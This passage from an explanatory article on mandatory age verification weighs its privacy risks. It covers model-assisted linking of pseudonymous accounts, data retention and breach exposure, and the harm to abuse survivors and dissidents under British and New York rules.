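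The two methods are most dangerous together. Suppose a dissident writes about politics on a foreign site that has never checked anyone's identity and would ignore a request from the dissident's government. The dissident also has an account on a domestic hobby forum that keeps identity records. A model could suggest that the same person writes on both sites, and the government could then order the forum to name the account's owner. The forum's identity check would then have exposed writing on a site that the law requiring the check doesn't reach. No known case has combined these steps, but models have linked accounts in tests, and courts have made platforms identify users. The link between the accounts would still be a guess, so the government might punish the wrong person.

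### Can better design remove the risk?

Regulators and the verification industry argue that the privacy objection applies only to bad systems. After *Paxton*, Iain Corby, who heads the Age Verification Providers Association, called modern age checks "effective, proportionate and privacy-preserving", according to Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash*. The association's members sell such checks. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has no commercial interest in them, and it also says newer methods can be "privacy friendly", according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO wants platforms to go further on age assurance*. In December 2026 the ICO published reviews of 14 providers and again said checks need not threaten privacy.

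Deanonymization research supports advocates of mandatory verification on one point, because a check that leaves nothing to connect an account to a name gives an attacker almost no help. EFF's claim about every verification method is therefore too broad. Ofcom found two social media services that process age data only on the user's device and receive little more than the result. Anonymous credentials also keep the user's identity from the site.

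Critics can reply that laws rarely require the best design. New York allows platforms to use zero-knowledge proofs but does not require them. In Britain, Ofcom lets platforms choose their method, and its October list includes matching a user's photo ID. A good main method may also have a worse fallback, such as the appeals process that put Discord users' documents at risk.

Fast deletion helps less than it may seem to. Ofcom reports that one pornography service's provider keeps face images and documents for up to an hour, while one social media service generally stores data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, or about 375,000 a day. If a single company had handled them all and kept a record of each, a thief who broke in for a moment would have found:

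| Time before deletion | Records in storage |
|---|---|
| One hour | about 16,000 |
| Three days | about 1.1 million |
| 30 days | about 11 million |

But the intruder at IDScan.net had access for about five months. Someone who copied every new record during that time would collect about 57 million, even if the company deleted each one after an hour. Short retention protects people checked before the break-in, but not those checked during it. A system that never receives the documents protects both groups.

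A record without a name can sometimes still be matched to one. Suppose a platform stores the time of each user's check, and an outside provider that handles 100,000 checks a day stores the same times beside people's names. If both files give only the date, a username could belong to any of 100,000 people. If they give the time to the second, there is on average about one check per second, so the time would often narrow a username to one or a few people. New York's five-year record needs only the date, which is much safer, but a platform that recorded the exact time could undo that protection unless the provider deleted its file.

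These are calculations from public figures, not findings from a published attack. They show that language models add little to the privacy case if the law forbids companies to keep records that identify users and companies comply, but make an already serious risk worse if the law only asks for careful handling and companies may keep account names with identity documents.

Even a well-designed system may deter visitors. A visitor asked for proof of age cannot tell whether the system uses an anonymous credential or stores passport details. One participant in Ofcom's research said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Ofcom recommends clearer explanations, but people who have read about breaches may not believe them.

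### Who has most to lose

Models can already recognize many prolific writers, so an identity record would often add little to the risk for their main accounts. It could greatly increase the risk for a second account that a writer uses rarely and only for a different subject.

For occasional posters, the verification record is a larger part of the danger. Models seldom recognize their comments, and even a correct guess may lead only to a username. Someone who has written 20 short posts about a divorce may have revealed too little for a model to identify them. But if a breach ties the account to their driver's licence, it identifies them however careful they were.

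People at risk face attackers the tests did not include. An abusive former partner is looking for one person and already knows the survivor's job, relatives and favourite expressions. The partner only needs to recognize the survivor's account, not search thousands of candidates, and could use a model to check many accounts for familiar details. With verification, a leaked document could also reveal the survivor's current address. For dissidents, the greater threat is usually a government that can lawfully demand records or buy stolen ones.

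Britain's plans could burden these people more than most. According to DCMS, many adults will not need a new check because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached, or uses an email address that has passed an age check elsewhere. Somebody who has abandoned an old account to escape a stalker has no such history on the new one. Attaching a credit card would give the platform a name, which the new account was meant to avoid. The exemptions therefore favour people with long online histories and leave those with newer pseudonyms to take the check.

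New York's rules are easier on survivors, who can skip the age check and still read and post, though they lose recommended posts and nighttime notifications. The rules also require platforms to take reasonable steps to detect people who hide or misstate their location, and EFF fears that this will lead to more location tracking and affect people who use VPNs. For someone in hiding, location tracking could be more dangerous than the age check.
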